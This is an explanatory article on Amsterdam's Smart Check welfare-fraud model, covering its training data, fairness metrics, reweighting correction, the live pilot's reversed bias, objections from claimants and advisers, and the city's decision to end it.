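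When the journalists asked for the code and documents in early 2023, the city handed them over at once. Privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and returned the totals. The journalists therefore had to place some trust in the staff. Staff couldn't reproduce the original split between training and test data, and some results differed slightly from the city's own bias report, although they pointed the same way.

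### What the city wanted to improve

A caseworker reads every welfare application in Amsterdam and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the applicant's home. Payments may stop during the investigation. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser who had been a social worker and a fraud investigator. Until 2007 the city visited every applicant. It once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

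The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find a problem in a larger share of those it investigated. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), it was less interested in catching fraudsters than in keeping people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much has to pay back the excess. One internal document projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

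Officials also knew that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and that the authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The scandal brought down the government in 2021.

### The target, the variables and the model

Smart Check predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy". It was trained on 3,400 past investigations, so it learned to predict the judgement of the city's own investigators. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation. Sennay Ghebreab, who heads an AI laboratory at the University of Amsterdam that the city consulted, warned that a model trained on old investigations would pick up old biases. Investigators also decided which of the model's flags were mistakes, so a prejudice they shared could have distorted the error rates.

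The files also differed from ordinary applications because investigators had labelled more than half of them worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the welfare population.

The model used 15 variables, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The team left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided likely proxies such as postcode. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a contribution from each variable, so staff can see what raised a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went for further checks.

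According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, employees made the decisions after an application was flagged. One checked whether it needed investigating, a second investigated it and a third decided on the benefit. The city wrote instructions and planned training to guard against automation bias.

### A measure that spread the burden

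The city chose to equalise what Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by everyone in that group. The false positive rate has the same numerator, but its denominator includes only the people in the group who did not need investigating. The city reasoned that needless investigations do harm, so every group should bear an equal share of them. It rejected equal precision because it thought precision reflected the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

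These are the first model's results by nationality:

| | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |

The model was harsher on people without Dutch nationality by the first three measures, but harsher on Dutch nationals by precision, because a larger share of the Dutch people it flagged were flagged by mistake. COMPAS made this conflict between measures famous.

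The table implies that about 47% of the Dutch applicants in these data, and 60% of the others, were investigation-worthy. If the city had brought the false positive share, the measure it chose, to 14% in both groups, the false positive rate would have been 26% for Dutch applicants and 35% for the rest. The groups would have carried equal burdens, but a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would still have been at greater risk than a Dutch one. A claimant who understood the difference would probably care more about that risk than about the group's share.

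### The first test and the correction

The team next ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch nationality were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch people, and men 14% more likely than women. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one.

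The city compared the model's errors with its caseworkers' and found the opposite pattern. The caseworkers had wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch people more often than others. Without that comparison, the team might have assumed that the model had copied the caseworkers' prejudices.

The team reweighted the training data to correct the model. As an invented example, suppose the files cover 100 Western applicants, 40 of them labelled investigation-worthy, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them labelled that way. Counting each of the 40 as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83 brings both totals to 50. The remaining files get the reverse weights, 0.83 for each Western applicant and 1.25 for each non-Western one. A variable that mainly reflects where someone comes from is then much less useful for predicting the label.

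The correction gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share on the old data, and internal testing suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in precision grew, and men remained as likely as before to be wrongly flagged because the team had corrected only for nationality.

The gap between full-time parents and other applicants also widened. The city didn't notice because its bias analysis never looked at whether applicants had children. Lighthouse Reports found this later. The omission is surprising because the city's old scorecard had counted parenthood as a risk. A welfare adviser who remembered the scorecard might have added parents to the groups to compare.

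Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, wrote to officials that fixing the average for migrants wouldn't guarantee fair treatment of migrant women, and that fixing that might still leave migrant women in certain postcodes worse off. He is right that reweighting by nationality doesn't ensure fairness for such subgroups. With a few thousand records, the city also had little chance of testing many of them.

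### Who approved and who objected

The city asked for several outside opinions. Its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. Staff also assessed the project's effects on privacy and human rights.

The people whom the model would score did not approve of it. A Participation Council of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups advised Amsterdam on welfare and work, so claimants had a voice, unlike citizens in most of the Dutch projects that Dankloff and colleagues studied. The team first presented its plans and the bias analysis it had done so far to the council in late 2021, and two more meetings followed.

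In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, it objected that using year of birth to predict irregularities was discriminatory, that the city was processing a great deal of personal data to find a few faulty applications, and that there was too little transparency and democratic control. The council put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%. That fits the city's own figures reasonably well, since caseworkers flagged about 7% and more than half of investigations found nothing.

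The team responded by cutting the number of variables and removing age, then continued the project. The council had improved the model but had not received an acceptable answer to its main question, whether the city should build one at all, and it stopped taking part.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed. He thought there was too much emotion in the group and that its members feared another scandal. He may have been right about the outcome, but research on other claimants suggests that such opposition was not unique to this group. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, offering a right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of it. If people object to being scored at all, a better scoring method does not address their objection.

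Amsterdam's elected councillors did not hear about the project until March 2023, the month the city had planned to begin the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to decide.

### The live pilot

The pilot ran until the summer of 2023, though accounts differ on when it started. The model scored nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation with consequences.

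It missed its main goals. According to Lighthouse Reports, the number of investigations rose instead of falling, and the model was hardly any better than caseworkers had been at finding applications that deserved one. The bias had also changed direction:

| | Who was wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women, Dutch nationals |
| First model | Men (by 14%), people without Dutch nationality (by 30%) |
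| Corrected model, old data | Men, parents; almost no gap between Western and non-Western nationals |
| Corrected model, pilot | Women (by 22%), Dutch nationals, applicants with children |

In the city's more favorable evaluation, summarized on Openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. On performance, the journalists' account is better supported, because they published their data and code and the city's summary contains no figures. But neither the city nor the journalists could make the most important comparison, between the model's selections and caseworkers' independent choices, because the model had taken over the selection of applications. If caseworkers had first recorded their own recommendations, as Allegheny County's workers do, the city would have known how each method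 treated the same applicants.

"Inconclusive" may be a fair description of at least part of the bias result. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a relative gap of 22%, chance could easily explain the difference. If it wrongly flagged 20% of the men and 24.4% of the women, the relative gap would be the same, but chance would be an unlikely explanation.

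### Why the correction did not hold

The model flagged too many people because it had learned from files in which more than half of the people deserved investigation, and was then used on a population in which few did. If 7% of 1,600 new applications, or 112, deserved investigation, and the first model's error rates for Dutch applicants applied to all of them, it would find 50 of the 112 and wrongly flag about 385 other people. Slightly more than one flag in nine would be right, compared with six in ten in the old data. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could have dealt with the excess by raising the threshold for flagging an application.

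A change in the mix of applicants can also make equal false positive shares unequal, even if the model stays the same. In the earlier example, the model wrongly flagged 14% of each group, with false positive rates of 26% for Dutch applicants and 35% for others. If only 7% of each group were investigation-worthy and those rates stayed the same, it would wrongly flag about 25% of the Dutch applicants and 32% of the others.

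But that gap would disadvantage people without Dutch nationality, and the pilot disadvantaged Dutch nationals. So the false positive rates themselves must have changed, unless the result was due to chance. Lighthouse Reports describes the reversal as less straightforward than the excess of flags and doesn't identify a cause.

The correction may have overshot. The weights had made the model more likely to flag people who resembled Western applicants, by an amount that balanced the old investigation files. Caseworkers had chosen the people in those files. If ordinary Dutch applicants differed from the Dutch applicants in the files, the same adjustment could have been too strong for them.

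The old data may also have been a poor test of the corrected model, because investigators had rechecked the applications that the first model flagged. The corrected model would have flagged some different ones, and the city could not know whether those flags were right unless somebody investigated them too.

Caseworkers might have narrowed this down by comparing the files of Dutch applicants whom the pilot wrongly flagged with similar files from the earlier test. They might have recognised a type of household or a change in the application form. De Koning and others on the team wanted perhaps another 12 months to test and refine the model.

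In early November 2023, de Zwart advised the city to stop because the model risked automating unequal treatment and nobody had shown that it was useful enough to justify that risk. Later that month, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot. He said afterwards that he would have found it very hard to defend a pilot that showed "enormous bias". On 17 April 2024, the elected council agreed not to extend or develop the model further.

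The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The total is rough because existing staff did much of the work. IJmker recalled a colleague asking whether the money could have paid for more people to contact residents personally.

### What people concluded from it

On the most favourable reading, the testing worked as intended. The city set conditions, found that the model didn't meet them and stopped before it had scored many people. That compares well with Rotterdam, which told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its own welfare model flagged vulnerable groups too often. But Amsterdam ran the decisive test on people who could suffer from the result, which is harder to defend. The city could have hidden the model's scores from caseworkers while they went on choosing which applicants to investigate, and had someone else who hadn't seen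 the scores check a random sample of the rest. That would have taken more staff time, but it would have exposed the over-flagging, and perhaps the reversed bias, without sending anyone to an investigator because of the model's score.

De Zwart and the Participation Council thought no result could have justified the project. De Zwart said the city had used every tool recommended for responsible AI on something that was "fundamentally a bad idea". He also argued that past data can't predict what citizens will do, but this doesn't quite fit Smart Check, which judged applications that people had already submitted. The council's argument about proportion is stronger. If about 3% of applications are fraudulent, nearly everyone whose data the model processes has done nothing wrong, and equal error rates don't change that. De Zwart suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to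 welfare but haven't applied. A false positive there would probably mean that someone receives an unnecessary letter.

This view still has strong support. In June 2026 Amnesty International called for a ban on governments using risk-profiling algorithms, and urged public bodies to stop using them without waiting for the ban (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*). Algorithm Audit takes a middle position. Its committee on welfare re-examinations considered complex training methods too hard to explain, but accepted profiling on certain criteria, such as missed appointments with the municipality. It also accepted age, which Amsterdam's claimants had singled out as discriminatory. So two carefully chosen panels can disagree about the same variable, and someone with political responsibility then has to choose between them.

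Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, objected that cancelling it was "a bit like no decision". The city went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch people more often. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people should hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, said the council had always said that the old process discriminated.

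Berkers is right that the bias remains, but that is a better argument for correcting the human process than for using Smart Check, which in the pilot was biased in the same direction and flagged more people. The city could change its instructions, have a second caseworker review a sample of decisions and publish the error rates by group each year, all without a model. It promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 had postponed it several times. It had also abolished the Participation Council (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024), so claimants will need another way to comment on the report.

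Measuring the bias doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it either. At UWV, a national benefits agency, an internal analysis found that the fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. The board had the analysis in December. Journalists reported it the following October, and the minister then asked for a thorough investigation, according to Gore-Langton (2026), in *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames*.
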